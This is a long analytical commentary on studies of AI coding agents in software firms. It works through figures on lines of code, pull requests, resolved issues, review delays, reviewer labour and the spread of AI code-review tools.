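In the August version, agents added about 1,494 lines per worker per month to a base of 5,017. The base is roughly 240 lines per working day, which is a lot to write by hand, so it probably includes files that programs generate, such as long lists of the outside software a project depends on. Generated files have much less effect on the number of commits and pull requests. Those also rose, by 20% and 23%, so the extra lines were probably not just padding.

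Most of the extra code arrived in extra pull requests, and each pull request grew only a little. If lines rise by 30% and pull requests by 23%, the average pull request gets about 6% longer (1.30 ÷ 1.23). The November figures also give 6%. In Jellyfish's own earlier research, AI-assisted pull requests contained 18% more code on average. The two results could both be right, because an 18% increase in a third of a firm's pull requests would raise the overall average by 6%. Reviewers at such a firm would have many more pull requests to read, each slightly longer.

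With assistants, lines of code rose by 12% and pull requests by only 5%, but neither increase is statistically significant, so the difference between them may be due to chance. If the difference is real, it would make sense for a tool that helps an engineer write a function but leaves her to pick up the next issue herself.

### How much more finished work

In the August version's estimate, workers each resolved about 0.12 more issues per month after their firms adopted agents. For 50 workers, that would be six more issues a month, along with about 75,000 more lines of code. That works out to more than 12,000 extra lines per extra issue, or about two and a half months of one worker's normal output. A text-message feature shouldn't need that much code, so if the estimate is right, most of the extra code did not lead to extra finished work.

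The estimate is uncertain, and Chen and Stratton could rule out only a rise of more than 12%. Even so, six more issues a month might be worthwhile for a firm if the agents were cheap enough.

In the November version, lines of code rose by 44% and resolved issues by 13.7%. That is a pass-through of about 0.31 (13.7 ÷ 44), meaning the percentage increase in finished work was a little under a third of the increase in code. Using pull requests, which rose by 35.7%, instead of lines gives a pass-through of about 0.38 (13.7 ÷ 35.7).

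Pull requests may be the better basis because a generated file doesn't inflate them, though a team can inflate them by splitting its work into smaller requests. The choice matters less than the uncertainty about finished work, which could have risen by anywhere from almost nothing to about 27%. If the 44% rise in code is exact, pass-through could be anywhere from near zero to about 0.6. Even at 0.6, about 40% of the coding gain would not become finished work.

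Pass-through may not have changed between the two versions. The August confidence interval for finished work included zero and ended at 12%, so the point estimate was probably no higher than 6%, which gives a pass-through of 0.2 or less. But the August data are also consistent with a pass-through of 0.31, which would mean a 9% rise in finished work (0.31 × 30), below the 12% limit. So firms may have finished more work in the November version simply because they wrote more code.

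The same arithmetic applies to assistants, which had essentially no effect on resolved issues in the November version, according to Woodruff. In the August version, assistants raised lines of code by an estimated 12%. With a pass-through of 0.31, finished work would have risen by less than 4%, which would be very hard to tell from zero. So there is no good evidence that firms turn a smaller share of their extra code into finished work with assistants than with agents. Assistants may just produce too little extra code for the effect on issues to be detectable.

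A November estimate for epics would help interpret the rise in issues, because a team completes an epic only when it completes the last issue in it. Suppose the dental-software firm's reminders epic has four issues. With help from agents, the team finishes three early, but the fourth is stuck because nobody has decided what to charge clinics for text messages, so the firm has resolved three issues and no epics.

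If firms across the sample completed more issues but not more epics, they might be finishing more pieces of projects without finishing more projects. They might also need more time, since epics take longer. There are also far fewer epics than issues, so an estimate for epics would probably be less precise.

### Did the size of an issue change?

The November figures imply that firms wrote about 27% more code for each issue they resolved (1.44 ÷ 1.137). If the issues had also become 27% bigger, finished work would have grown by 44%, as much as the code did. Issues could plausibly have grown, since an engineer with an agent might open a single issue for "let patients choose how and when we contact them" where she would once have opened three.

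Issues could also have become smaller. A manager who thinks agents do better with short, precise tasks might split one issue into three before handing them over. The firm would then resolve more issues without doing more work, and 13.7% would be an overestimate.

To see whether the tasks had changed after adoption, Chen and Stratton compared how long issues were predicted to take. The predicted time for a given task should stay the same when the tools get faster, so a change in the average would suggest that the tasks had changed. Actual times wouldn't be enough to tell, since an issue might take less time because it is smaller or because an agent wrote the code, and more time because it waited for review.

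To make such predictions, a researcher typically trains a model on issues that engineers have already resolved. The model estimates how long other issues would take, based on which features went with longer or shorter jobs. Ideally, the training examples come from before the firms had AI, because otherwise the estimates would be based on times that AI had already shortened.

To sort issues by type of work for their earlier post, Chen and Stratton turned each description into a list of 384 numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings had similar lists, and fed those numbers to a neural network. A network trained on days instead of types could predict how long an issue would take, and the August version may well use a similar method.

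The average predicted time did not change after adoption, so issues probably did not grow by 27%, but Chen and Stratton might have missed a 5% increase. If issues were 5% bigger, finished work would really have risen by about 19% (1.137 × 1.05), and pass-through would be 0.44 instead of 0.31. A modest change in issue size could therefore noticeably raise or lower pass-through, but it is unlikely to explain the whole gap between the growth in code and the growth in finished work.

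The check also depends on how well the records describe the work. Suppose an issue still reads "add text reminders", but the engineer now has an agent add error messages in four languages, which she wouldn't have bothered with before. The predicted length stays the same although she has done more. If engineers start using AI to write their issue descriptions, the descriptions would probably get longer and more detailed, and a model that relies on the text might overestimate the size of the job. The August check also uses data only to March 2026, so it doesn't cover changes over the following summer.

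### Useful work that issues miss

According to the German programme Software Architektur im Stream, what matters in the end is whether firms create more useful features and get them to customers. The number of resolved issues is a rough measure of this and can understate or overstate it.

The estimated increase in finished work is too low if engineers use the time they save for improvements that they don't record as issues. Jellyfish suggests that these could include better documentation and work on technical debt, the accumulated shortcuts in a program that make later changes slower and riskier.

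Whether this kind of work counts as finished depends on how a team keeps its records. An engineer who opens and resolves an issue called "tidy up the reminder code" adds one to the firm's count of finished work, but if she tidies up the same code while adding text messages, the tidying isn't counted separately. The same is true of tests. Agents make these unrecorded improvements much easier, since an engineer can ask for ten more tests in one sentence, so issue counts may leave out more of them than they used to.

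Issue counts can also miss internal tools. An engineer might get an agent to write a small program that finds mistyped phone numbers in the clinics' records, use it for an afternoon and never open an issue for it. If she saves it on GitHub, the firm has 400 more lines of code that add nothing to its issue count. The program was still useful, because the text messages now reach the right patients.

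Some of these benefits should eventually show up in the issue count. Engineers can build new features faster when the code is cleaner, and better tests let them change old features with less fear of breaking them. A firm that spends the spring reducing technical debt ought to resolve more issues by the autumn. If finished work still lags far behind code after several years, hidden improvements will be a less convincing explanation for the gap.

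There is also a little evidence against the idea that engineers have moved on to more valuable work. According to Jellyfish, the preliminary version of the study found "no observable shift toward higher-value work". It isn't clear how much of the AI use in that version involved agents, though.

Customers can also gain by getting the same features sooner. An engineer who has eight issues a month and finishes each two days earlier still resolves eight, so a monthly count would show no improvement. In their earlier post, Chen and Stratton measured the share of a worker's monthly tasks completed within ten days. Assistants had a larger effect on this share for tasks that rely on coding and need little knowledge of the company. With agents, longer waits for review may use up the days that faster coding saves.

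On the other hand, the extra issues may be worth less than the usual ones. Firms generally try to do their most valuable work first, so the extra work they do with agents was probably lower on the list, particularly at firms that give AI only low-risk work. If the dental-software firm has agents clear forty old requests to move a button or change its colour, it resolves forty more issues, but few clinics notice.

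Agents could even raise the count of resolved issues by making mistakes, because each bug that someone reports and fixes counts as one. But this probably doesn't explain the November result, because Woodruff reports no significant change in bug reports per developer after adoption. The estimate was a very slight fall.

Despite these faults, resolved issues are a much better measure of output than lines of code, because somebody has to think a piece of work is worth describing before it becomes an issue, and somebody has to decide that it is finished. The gap between code and output also appears outside Jira. Demirer and colleagues counted releases instead of issues and also found a much smaller gain in output than in coding.

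### Why the estimates rose between August and November

The simplest explanation is that firms had more time in the November version to finish what they had started. The business news site Quartz (2026), writing about Demirer and colleagues' study, points out that code written today may ship weeks or months later. If a study ends too early, its data would include the code but not the finished work that resulted.

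For example, suppose agents eventually raise a firm's finished work by 15%, but nothing happens for the first two months because the new code is still going through review and testing. The average rise is 10% over the first six months and a little over 12% over the first eleven. Five more months of data would raise the estimate by about two percentage points even if nothing changed at the firm.

A lag of this kind doesn't explain why the estimate for lines of code rose from 30% to 44%, because GitHub records a line when an engineer adds it, however long the line takes to reach a customer. Something else must have raised the estimates for code, such as heavier use of agents, better agents, or a change in the sample.

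Heavier use is quite likely, because the August data covered an early period. Autonomous coding agents became widely available only in mid-2025, according to Quartz. According to a conference talk summarised by AI Engineer (2025), 44% of companies had used a fully autonomous agent over three months, but mostly to try it out, and these agents accounted for less than 0.2% of merged pull requests. The true share was probably higher, because the count could miss work that an agent did and a person then committed.

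These early months would have made up a larger share of the data in the August version than in the November version. A firm that adopted an agent in September 2025 had used it for seven months by the end of March 2026 and for twelve by the end of August. If its engineers spent the first four months experimenting, those months were more than half of the time after adoption in the August version but only a third in the November version. The average effect would rise as the early months, when the effect was small, became a smaller share of the data.

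The agents may also have improved over those five months. Demirer and colleagues found larger coding gains with newer generations of tools, so any improvement probably made some difference. That effect is hard to separate from the effect of practice, because engineers were getting better agents and more practice at the same time.

Comparing firms that adopted at different times would help separate the effect of the products from the effect of practice. In August 2026, a firm that had started in September 2025 and one that had started in June 2026 could buy the same products, but the first had nine more months of practice. If both had gained about the same amount of code, the products would matter more than the practice. A much larger gain at the first firm would suggest that practice mattered more, unless early adopters were already better at using new tools.

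The sample also shrank by 63 firms between the August and November versions. If the firms that left had gained little from agents, removing them would raise the average, but probably not from 30% to 44%. Suppose all 718 firms in the August version had adopted agents and counted equally, and the 63 that left had gained no code at all. Removing them would raise the average gain in lines to only 33%. If just half of the 718 had adopted agents, and all 63 were among them, the average would rise to about 36%. To reach 44%, the firms that left would have to have written considerably less code after adopting agents, or many more than 63 would have to have left and been replaced by new customers.

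Other changes to the data are harder to assess. Firms that first adopted agents between April and August 2026 would have been comparison firms in the August version and adopters in the November one. Chen and Stratton may also have changed how they count activity, which would help explain the jump in recorded events.

The effect on finished work may not have grown, because the August and November results overlap so much that a true rise of around 10% would be consistent with both. The larger gain in code is more likely to reflect a real change, and the most natural explanation is heavier use of better agents. It is unknown how much of the change came from practice, the tools or the different set of firms.

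Chen and Stratton could measure the effect of the sample by running the analysis on the November firms with data only to March 2026. If lines of code still rose by about 30%, the five extra months would account for the increase to 44%. If they rose by close to 44%, the increase would have to come from the change in firms or in how the researchers counted their work.

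## Why pull requests took longer to review

After firms adopted agents, their pull requests spent about 50% longer in review. Reviewers also left more comments and asked for changes nearly twice as often. Chen and Stratton conclude that slow review is why so much extra code led to so little extra finished work. The evidence for the slowdown is good, but it is harder to show that the slowdown held back finished work, because a firm can take longer over each pull request and still finish just as many.

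### How much slower review became

The August figures below come from Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026), which quotes the technology site Ars Technica, and from Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), which was written by AI. The November figures come from Woodruff.

| After firms adopted agents | August version | November version |
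|---|---|---|
| Time from submission to merge | up 49% | – |
| Time from submission to approval | – | up 56.1% |
| Time waiting for a reviewer | – | up 59.9% |
| Time in active review | – | up 58.5% |
| Comments per pull request | up 35% | up 38.6% |
| Share of pull requests with changes requested | up 12 points, from 13% | – |
| Size of pull requests | no significant change | – |
| Bug reports per developer | – | no significant change |

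The 49% and the 56.1% measure slightly different things, so they don't show that review slowed further between the two versions. The August figure covers the time until the code is merged into the main branch, while the November figure covers only the time until approval. An approved pull request may not be merged right away, perhaps because an automated test is still running or the engineer has gone home.

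In the November version, the wait for a reviewer and the "active review" that followed both grew by almost 60%. GitHub doesn't record how long anyone spends reading, so "active review" probably means something like the time between a reviewer's first comment and the final approval. If the colleague at the dental-software firm comments on Monday morning, the engineer fixes the problem on Tuesday and the colleague approves on Wednesday morning, that would count as two days of active review, even if they spent only forty minutes on it.

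Waiting and active review each grew by more than the total time to approval, which is a little odd. If the total consisted only of those two parts, it should have grown by between 58.5% and 59.9%. The researchers may have had complete timings for only some pull requests. The difference is too small to matter much.

A more serious problem is that a few very slow pull requests can raise an average a lot. Suppose 99 out of 100 pull requests take one day and the last one takes 101 days because everybody forgot about it. The average is two days. If a second one also takes 101 days, the average rises to three days, an increase of 50%, although the other 98 still take one day. An estimate for the median pull request, the one in the middle when they are ranked by time, would show whether the typical engineer waits longer.

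A few forgotten pull requests are unlikely to explain all of the August results. Reviewers requested changes on about 25% of pull requests, up from 13%. That increase is roughly one pull request in every eight, which is too many for a few forgotten ones to account for.

### More pull requests and worse pull requests

Agents could slow down review by adding to the number of pull requests or by making each one harder to approve. If the engineers submit more pull requests of the usual quality, the colleague who reviews the text-message feature spends as long as before on each one but takes longer to get to it. If they submit the usual number but the code is worse, he might get to the feature on time, notice that it fails for patients with no mobile number, write a comment, and read the code again after the engineer has fixed it.

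More pull requests would lengthen the wait for review, but they wouldn't give reviewers a reason to comment more on each one. A reviewer with a long queue might even skim and comment less. The increases in comments and requested changes therefore suggest that something about the code, or what reviewers expected of it, had also changed.

The two times in the November version are less helpful for separating the causes. Worse code can also lengthen the wait, because a reviewer who spends longer on one bad pull request gets to the next one later. More pull requests can also lengthen active review, if it includes the time a corrected pull request waits for a second review.

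Reviews could have taken longer because the code needed more repair or because reviewers had 23% more pull requests to get through. The paper doesn't measure how much of the delay comes from each cause. Pipeline Mag acknowledges this but argues that code quality is the main problem, because pull requests took longer to review without getting bigger. The finding on size does rule out the simplest alternative, that reviewers had more to read in each pull request. (The figures for code imply a rise of about 6% in size, which would be easy to miss.)

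A rough calculation, which is not one of Chen and Stratton's results, suggests that both matter. It makes the simplifying assumption that each round of review has the same chance, *p*, of ending with a request for changes, which leads to another round. The average number of rounds per pull request is then 1 ÷ (1 − *p*).

When *p* rises from 13% to 25%, the average number of rounds per pull request rises from 1.15 to 1.33, an increase of about 16%. The firm also has 23% more pull requests, so the total number of rounds rises by about 43% (1.23 × 1.16). On these assumptions, the extra pull requests add somewhat more to reviewers' workload than the extra rework does, since they alone would have raised the total by 23%, compared with 16% for rework alone.

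Rework alone can't explain the delay. If every round took as long as before, 16% more rounds would make the average review 16% longer. To reach 49%, each round would also have to take about 28% longer (1.49 ÷ 1.16), which could be because reviewers are busier or have more to say.

Second rounds are probably shorter than first ones, since the reviewer may only need to check a correction, so the 43% would overstate the extra work. But it also leaves out the extra comments within each round. In the August version, the number of pull requests rose 23% and comments per pull request rose 35%, so reviewers wrote about 66% more comments in total. With the November figures, the increase is about 88% (1.357 × 1.386).

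Reviewers also requested changes more often. Of every 100 pull requests that engineers submitted before they had agents, 87 went through without a formal request for changes. With agents, engineers submitted 123 for every 100 they had submitted before, and about 92 of those went through without one. The number that needed no formal changes rose by only about 6%, while the number sent back for changes went from 13 to 31. Most of the 31 may well have been merged into the shared code in the end, but somebody had to spend more time on each of them first.

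Poor code is only one of several reasons a pull request from an agent might need more attention. Harjot Gill, the head of CodeRabbit, which sells AI tools for code review, told VentureBeat that firms used to filter ideas before anyone wrote code, because engineers' time was expensive. Now anyone can go straight from an idea to code, he said, so "review is the only gate left" (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). If Gill is right, some of the extra requests for changes are disagreements about what to build. At the dental-software firm, a reviewer now opens 300 lines of working code before rejecting the kind of bad idea that a product manager used to reject in a two-minute conversation.

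Reviewers may also find AI-generated code harder to follow. Kerner reports on a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, in which only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human ones. A reviewer who doesn't understand something will ask about it, which adds a comment even if the code is fine. The answer may also take longer if the engineer who submitted the code first has to work out what the agent did.

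In the same survey, half of the respondents said each developer was opening at least 25% more pull requests after adopting AI coding tools, which is close to what Chen and Stratton found. Respondents also thought pull requests were getting bigger. Chen and Stratton did not find this, and their records are a more reliable measure of size than respondents' impressions. Forty-five percent of respondents named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. CodeRabbit sponsored the survey and would benefit from the conclusion that firms need help with review.

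### Would slower review reduce finished work?

Pull requests can take longer to review without output falling, as long as reviewers keep up with the number coming in. Similarly, if the post takes four days instead of three, each letter arrives later, but the postal service still delivers as many letters a week as people send.

The simplest textbook model of a queue shows how large the delay can get without any loss of output. Engineers submit pull requests at random times, some reviews take longer than others, and the average time from submission to approval is

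1 ÷ (number reviewers can handle per week − number submitted per week).

Suppose reviewers can handle ten pull requests a week and engineers submit six. The average review time, including the wait, is about 1.25 working days. If engineers adopt agents and submit 23% more, or 7.4 a week, the average rises 54%, to about 1.9 working days. That is close to the delay Chen and Stratton measured. But reviewers in this example still approve all 7.4 pull requests each week, so finished work would also rise by 23% if it depended only on approvals.

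Adding rework makes the delay much worse but still doesn't reduce output. If each pull request needs 16% more rounds, reviewers can handle only about 8.6 a week instead of ten, and the average time rises to about four days, more than three times what it was at the start. They still approve 7.4 a week. (At real firms, some people moved into reviewing, which would have shortened the wait.)

Longer reviews reduce output slightly at first. If reviews take three days instead of two, work that would have finished on the last day of the first month finishes in the second, which lowers the first month's output by about a twentieth. After that, each month gains as much delayed work from the previous month as it loses to the next, so the monthly count returns to normal.

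If finished work barely rose while engineers submitted 23% or 36% more pull requests, the extra ones might be stuck in a growing queue, abandoned, or merged into the shared code without completing any Jira issues.

When pull requests keep arriving faster than a team can review them, the wait soon becomes very long. The imaginary team that submits thirteen a week and can review only ten would have 78 waiting after six months, and a new one would wait nearly eight weeks for its turn. At a firm where reviews used to take a day or two, that would be an increase of several thousand percent. The average rise was much smaller, about 60%, so reviewers at most firms were probably keeping up, if with difficulty.

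But the average could hide some firms where reviewers weren't keeping up. A pull request has no approval time until somebody approves it, so those still waiting may not count towards the average. This is a particular problem near the end of the data. Pull requests that engineers submitted in late August 2026 would have had an approval time by the end of the month only if they were approved quickly.

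Abandoned pull requests are a more plausible explanation than an ever-growing queue, because an engineer loses less by giving up on code that an agent wrote. If she has spent two days on the text-message feature and the reviewer finds a serious problem, she'll almost certainly fix it. If an agent wrote it in ten minutes, she might close the pull request and have the agent start again. She could also have three agents try the same feature, submit all three attempts and keep the best, which would give the firm three pull requests but only one finished feature.

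*The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) compared pull requests from agents and people on GitHub and found higher rejection rates for the agents. Projects also closed agents' rejected pull requests significantly faster than people's, for every agent except Devin. A quick rejection takes little of a reviewer's time, so a firm could have many more abandoned pull requests without much of a review queue. These results are from early agents, and newer ones may do better.

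The same research found that projects dealt with pull requests from Codex about ten times faster than with those from people. This doesn't necessarily contradict Chen and Stratton's finding, because the research compares agents' pull requests with people's, while Chen and Stratton compare whole firms before and after adoption. At a firm, a colleague might approve an agent's small correction within minutes while an engineer's own work waits behind twenty such corrections. The researchers who studied the Codex pull requests also worried that such fast decisions meant nobody was reviewing the code very deeply, and firms with strict review processes may not allow that.

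If engineers used to abandon 10% of their pull requests, they would now have to abandon about 25% to explain the gap. Out of every 100 they used to submit, 90 would have joined the shared code. With the November figures, they now submit about 136. If the number that join rises only as much as finished work, by 13.7%, it reaches about 102, and engineers abandon the rest. That is a big change, but it is possible when code takes so little effort to write.

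If engineers abandoned no more work than before, each issue must now take more pull requests. The November figures imply about 19% more pull requests per resolved issue (1.357 ÷ 1.137). Even at the top of the August version's range for finished work, a 12% rise, the increase would be about 10%. Some of these extra pull requests could be tests and tidying up that nobody recorded as an issue. Others could be corrections to earlier pull requests, or one piece of work split into several parts for easier review. In all of these cases, finished work would lag behind code even if reviewers approved everything.

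Chen and Stratton's estimates for review don't distinguish between these explanations. It would be most useful to know how agents affected the number of pull requests that firms merge. If merged pull requests rose by about as much as submitted ones, reviewers were slower but let the extra code through, and the gap between code and finished work must arise at a later stage or in how much each pull request contributes. If merged pull requests rose only about as much as finished work, the extra code wasn't getting through review. GitHub records whether each pull request is open, merged or closed, so the researchers should be able to check this.

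Data from CircleCI, whose software automatically builds and tests code, favour the second possibility. O'Reilly, a technology publisher, reports that 28 million of CircleCI's automated runs show a great deal of activity on separate branches but flat or falling activity on the main branch. One would expect this pattern if much of the new code never got through review. However, an agent may run the tests repeatedly while working on a single task, which would add to the activity on its branch without producing more pull requests. Unlike Chen and Stratton's comparison, this one also doesn't isolate the effect of adopting agents.

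Automated tests can also hold up a pull request. Fiona Fung, a director of engineering for Claude Code at Anthropic, said in a June 2026 talk that writing code rarely slows her team down any more, according to O'Reilly. She said the delays now come from checking the code, reviewing it and making sure it is secure, and she also singled out the automated systems that build and test it. A pull request that waits three hours for tests takes three hours longer to merge even if a reviewer is free, so some of the August version's 49% may come from waiting for tests rather than for reviewers.

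Chen and Stratton connect review with finished work partly through an economic model in which agents affect both the number and quality of pull requests. Comparing firms would be a more direct test. If review is the limit, firms where reviews slowed the most should have turned the smallest share of their extra code into finished work, and firms with reviewers to spare should have done much better. Review would be a much weaker explanation if that share was just as low at firms where reviews stayed quick.

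### Did reviewers become stricter?

Reviewers might have left more comments and requested more changes because they raised their standards after firms adopted agents, rather than because the code got worse.

According to Pipeline Mag, a junior engineer interviewed by Chen and Stratton said that people could make commits very quickly but that "code review was still the bottleneck". Only one senior engineer could approve changes on the project, and they looked at the junior engineer's work about once a week. The firm where they worked had introduced senior approval for AI-generated code after outages.

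When one person reviews pull requests once a week, a new one waits three and a half days on average, because it could arrive at any time in the week. The number of pull requests waiting has little effect on the delay, as long as the reviewer can get through them all in one sitting. Each request for changes adds another full week, so the average review takes about four and a half days if the reviewer asks for changes in 13% of rounds, and almost six if it's 25%. At this firm, reviewing twice a week would help more than writing fewer pull requests.

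New approval rules at a minority of firms could account for the whole average delay. Suppose reviews take one day at each of five firms. One firm starts requiring senior approval, and its reviews now take three and a half days. The average across the five firms rises 50%, to one and a half days, although nothing has changed at the other four.

But the same explanation doesn't work for requested changes. If only one firm in five were responsible for the 12-point rise in the average, the share at those firms would have to rise by 60 points, from 13% to 73%. It is hard to imagine reviewers sending back nearly three quarters of pull requests, so the rise must be more widespread.

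Formal rules also don't seem very common. Kerner reports that only 14% of respondents in the LeadDev survey said their organisations had clearly defined and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code, and those standards wouldn't all be strict. The firms in the survey may differ from Jellyfish's customers, and a firm can require senior approval without clear standards for what the senior engineer should look for. Still, the survey makes it less likely that official policies explain most of what Chen and Stratton found.

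Reviewers can become stricter without a policy. After reading about outages at other companies, the colleague at the dental-software firm might check anything an agent wrote more carefully. He might also start formally requesting changes on GitHub for problems he used to mention in ordinary comments. The share of pull requests with changes requested would then rise even if he found the same problems as before. The 35% rise in comments suggests that this switch was not the only cause.

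The bug report figures give some support to the idea that reviewers became more careful. Suppose that, before agents, 20 out of 100 pull requests contained a fault and reviewers caught 80% of the faults, so four got through. With 36% more pull requests and the same fault rate, there would be about 27 faults, and between five and six would get through. If agents also doubled the fault rate, there would be about 54, and eleven would get through. Reviewers would then have to catch about 93% of the faults to keep the number getting through at four.

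In the November version, bug reports per developer did not rise significantly. If the code did get worse, reviewers probably caught a larger share of the faults. Both worse code and stricter review would then help explain the longer review times. Woodruff takes roughly this view. He had expected overloaded reviewers to approve everything, but he now thinks review still works as a safeguard under a heavy load.

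This argument assumes that bug reports are a good guide to faults, but some faults aren't found for months. It also assumes that agents write worse code than people. If they don't, reviewers would have had to improve only a little, from catching 80% of faults to about 85%.

A blind comparison could show whether the code got worse or reviewers became stricter. A researcher could take pull requests from before and after a firm adopted agents, remove the dates and anything else that reveals their origin, and have the same engineers review them all. More problems in the later pull requests would mean the code had got worse, while about the same number would mean reviewers had become stricter. The researcher could also look at pull requests that people wrote without an agent. If reviewers were asking for more changes to those as well, higher standards would be a likely reason, though it can be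 difficult to tell which code an agent helped write.

If the problem is a slow approval rule, a firm can change it or give more people the authority to approve. If the problem is poor code, Chen and Stratton write that relief "would require improvements in the technology itself", as quoted in Pipeline Mag. Better agents had not obviously helped by August 2026, since the increase in comments was about the same in the November version (38.6%) as in the August version (35%). But firms were probably using agents for more of their work by then, which could have offset an improvement in the average agent's code.

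The right response probably also varies from team to team. Engineers disagree about whether agents make review a bottleneck, according to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), which used a language model to help analyse 3,100 engineering blog posts and Reddit threads from a collection of 38,709. The researchers used these opinions to build a theory that agents can make software better or worse, depending on team members' expertise and how they organise reviews. Opinions can't show how often each outcome occurs, but the theory fits the junior engineer's account, in which the agents were fast and everything waited for one person's weekly visit.

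## Who does the reviewing, and what AI review tools add

Firms put more people onto code review after they adopted agents, but pull requests still took longer. In the August version, the share of workers who reviewed code rose 14%, according to Pipeline Mag. A firm of 100 people with 50 reviewers would have gone to 57. According to November estimates reported by Woodruff, coding labour fell by 22.7% and review labour rose by 43.4%.

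Those two percentages are measured against different amounts of work. If every hour that left coding went into review, then review took about 34% of the combined time before agents and about 49% afterwards. That would fit what Josh King, technology chief of the AI firm &above, told LeadDev: review is now "about half of a developer's job". King's firm used to have three or four open pull requests at a time on a project and now has more than twenty. But if review started at only 20% of the combined time, then for every 100 combined hours, coding lost about 18 and review gained about nine. The other nine went to other work, perhaps planning or writing instructions for agents.

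### Why review is hard to expand

Review labour grew only slightly faster than the number of pull requests, which rose 35.7% in the November version. Labour per pull request therefore went up by about 6% (1.434 ÷ 1.357), while the time from submission to approval went up by 56.1%. If the labour estimate is right, most of the added time is waiting. The text-message feature sits there until the right colleague is free, and sits there again after the engineer has corrected it. (The labour estimate is probably shakier than the timings, because GitHub doesn't record hours spent reading.)

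Reading a line of code also takes a fairly fixed amount of time. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites research suggesting that reviewers should go no faster than 200 lines an hour if they want to keep finding faults. At that speed, the 1,494 extra lines per worker in the August version would take about seven and a half hours a month to review, on top of about 25 hours for the 5,017 lines each worker added before. The actual times are probably lower, since reviewers generally don't read generated files line by line.

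A bigger difficulty is that not everyone can review the code. According to Woodruff, people who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews in the November data. "Knew" probably means they had changed or reviewed the same part of the program before, which GitHub's records would show.

Woodruff sets a second figure, 17.2%, beside the 82.8% and seems to treat it as the share expected if firms picked reviewers at random. If so, reviewers are nearly five times as likely to know the code as chance would predict. But the two figures add up to exactly 100%, so the 17.2% may simply be the remaining reviews, by people who didn't know the code. In that case, the 82.8% is harder to interpret because there is no benchmark. On a team of six that has looked after one program for years, almost any reviewer would know almost any piece of code, so picking reviewers at random might produce 82.8% too.

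Even a real fivefold difference wouldn't prove that reviewers need to know the code. Firms may send pull requests to the same people out of habit, or because their software suggests whoever last edited the file. But knowing the code can help a reviewer catch problems. Suppose three of the twelve engineers at the dental-software firm know the reminder code. Another engineer could check that the text-message feature runs and has sensible tests, but she might not know that families often share one phone number in the clinics' records, so a teenager's reminder would go to a parent.

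Woodruff concludes that a firm can't solve the problem by hiring. That is right for the first few months, because a new engineer has to learn the code before reviewing it well, but it is less obviously true over a year or two. A firm can spread knowledge of its code by having a fourth engineer sit in on reviews of the reminders, though this takes time from the three people who have the least to spare.

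Agents may reduce the number of people who know the code, because an engineer who delegates a feature may not learn how it works, as they would by writing it. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) found some evidence of this at a large multinational software company, probably Microsoft, where three of the paper's four authors work. The researchers interviewed 24 developers, most of them chosen for their heavy review loads, and then surveyed 2,590 in July and August 2026. Of the survey respondents, 49% said that code authors who couldn't explain their own changes had become more common since AI began writing code, and 26% said less common. Sixty-two percent agreed that their dealings with code authors felt less like mentoring, and 19% disagreed.

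Developers split 43% to 38% on whether review had become less useful for keeping up with the codebase, which is too close to call. They see less teaching and more authors who don't understand what they submit, but no clear loss of knowledge among reviewers. Such a loss might take years to appear, since today's reviewers learned the code when they had to write it.

### What an AI reviewer does

An AI reviewer is a language model connected to the system that holds a firm's pull requests. When the engineer submits the text-message feature, the tool compares the new code with the old, looks up related files if it can, and posts comments on specific lines. It might flag, for example, that the program will try to send a text even when the phone number is blank. The tool may also offer replacement code. Atlassian's *What is Rovo Dev Code Reviews?* describes suggestions that the engineer can apply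 with one click.

Judging whether AI review comments are good is harder than producing them. GitHub tests its own tool, Copilot code review, on code with known faults. According to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*, it also tracks whether developers give comments a thumbs-up and whether they resolve the problem before merging. The last measure can count bad comments as successes. One developer interviewed by Newman and colleagues had seen AI comments that made no sense but looked reasonable, so coworkers changed the code to match and introduced new problems. In *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (July 2026), Lin, Liang and colleagues still described the empirical evidence on these tools as limited.

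A comment from an AI reviewer doesn't replace a colleague's approval. GitHub treats commenting and approving as separate actions, and a firm can require a person's approval before anyone merges code into its main branch. So the colleague still has to read the text-message feature, and may also have to decide whether the tool's five comments are correct. One interviewee avoided running AI on other people's pull requests because whoever runs it has to check what it produces.

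A lack of comments from the tool isn't approval either. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 54% of respondents said AI comments failed to catch all the important issues at least half the time. Approval also means that a particular person has accepted the change, and the firm can ask that person about it when something breaks.

### Most firms have AI reviewers, but few pull requests do

According to Pipeline Mag, nearly 80% of the firms in the August version had used AI review tools by March 2026, but the tools wrote only 23.3% of review comments and appeared on only 10.8% of pull requests. A firm can count as a user even if only one team turned the tool on for one project. Of these findings, Woodruff's account of the November version confirms only that 79.1% of firms had used the tools and that people still do most of the reviewing.

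AI review tools still spread quickly. Jellyfish's *The Real Impact of AI Code Review Agents* covered 400 companies between May and July 2025. Three quarters of them had tried at most one AI review tool in the previous three months, and most users were still experimenting.

If the 23.3% and the 10.8% cover the same pull requests, an AI reviewer left more than twice as many comments on each pull request it reviewed, on average, as the average pull request gets from people and tools together (23.3 ÷ 10.8 ≈ 2.2). That would explain some of the complaints at Newman and colleagues' company, where 39% of respondents said there were too many AI comments at least half the time, and 53% said the comments were too wordy or complicated.

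AI review tools may also explain part of the rise in comments after firms adopted agents. In the August version, comments per pull request rose 35%. If that count includes AI comments, and AI wrote 23.3% of comments after adoption and none before, comments from people would have risen by less than 4% (1.35 × 0.767 = 1.035). This is an extreme case, because AI reviewers were rarer in the earlier months and some firms used them before adopting coding agents. But if Chen and Stratton didn't remove AI comments, the 35% is weaker evidence that agents' code got worse. The near doubling in requests for changes is stronger evidence, provided that AI reviewers mostly leave ordinary comments rather than formally requesting changes.

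However, the 10.8% figure misses AI help that leaves no trace on GitHub. Of the developers Newman and colleagues asked about using AI in review, 79% used it to understand a pull request, and 46% had it draft comments and posted only some of them. If the colleague at the dental-software firm asks a chatbot to explain the texting code and then writes his own comment, GitHub records a human review. AI therefore plays a larger part in reviewing than the tools' own comments suggest, at least at companies like that one.

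### Does AI review help people keep up?

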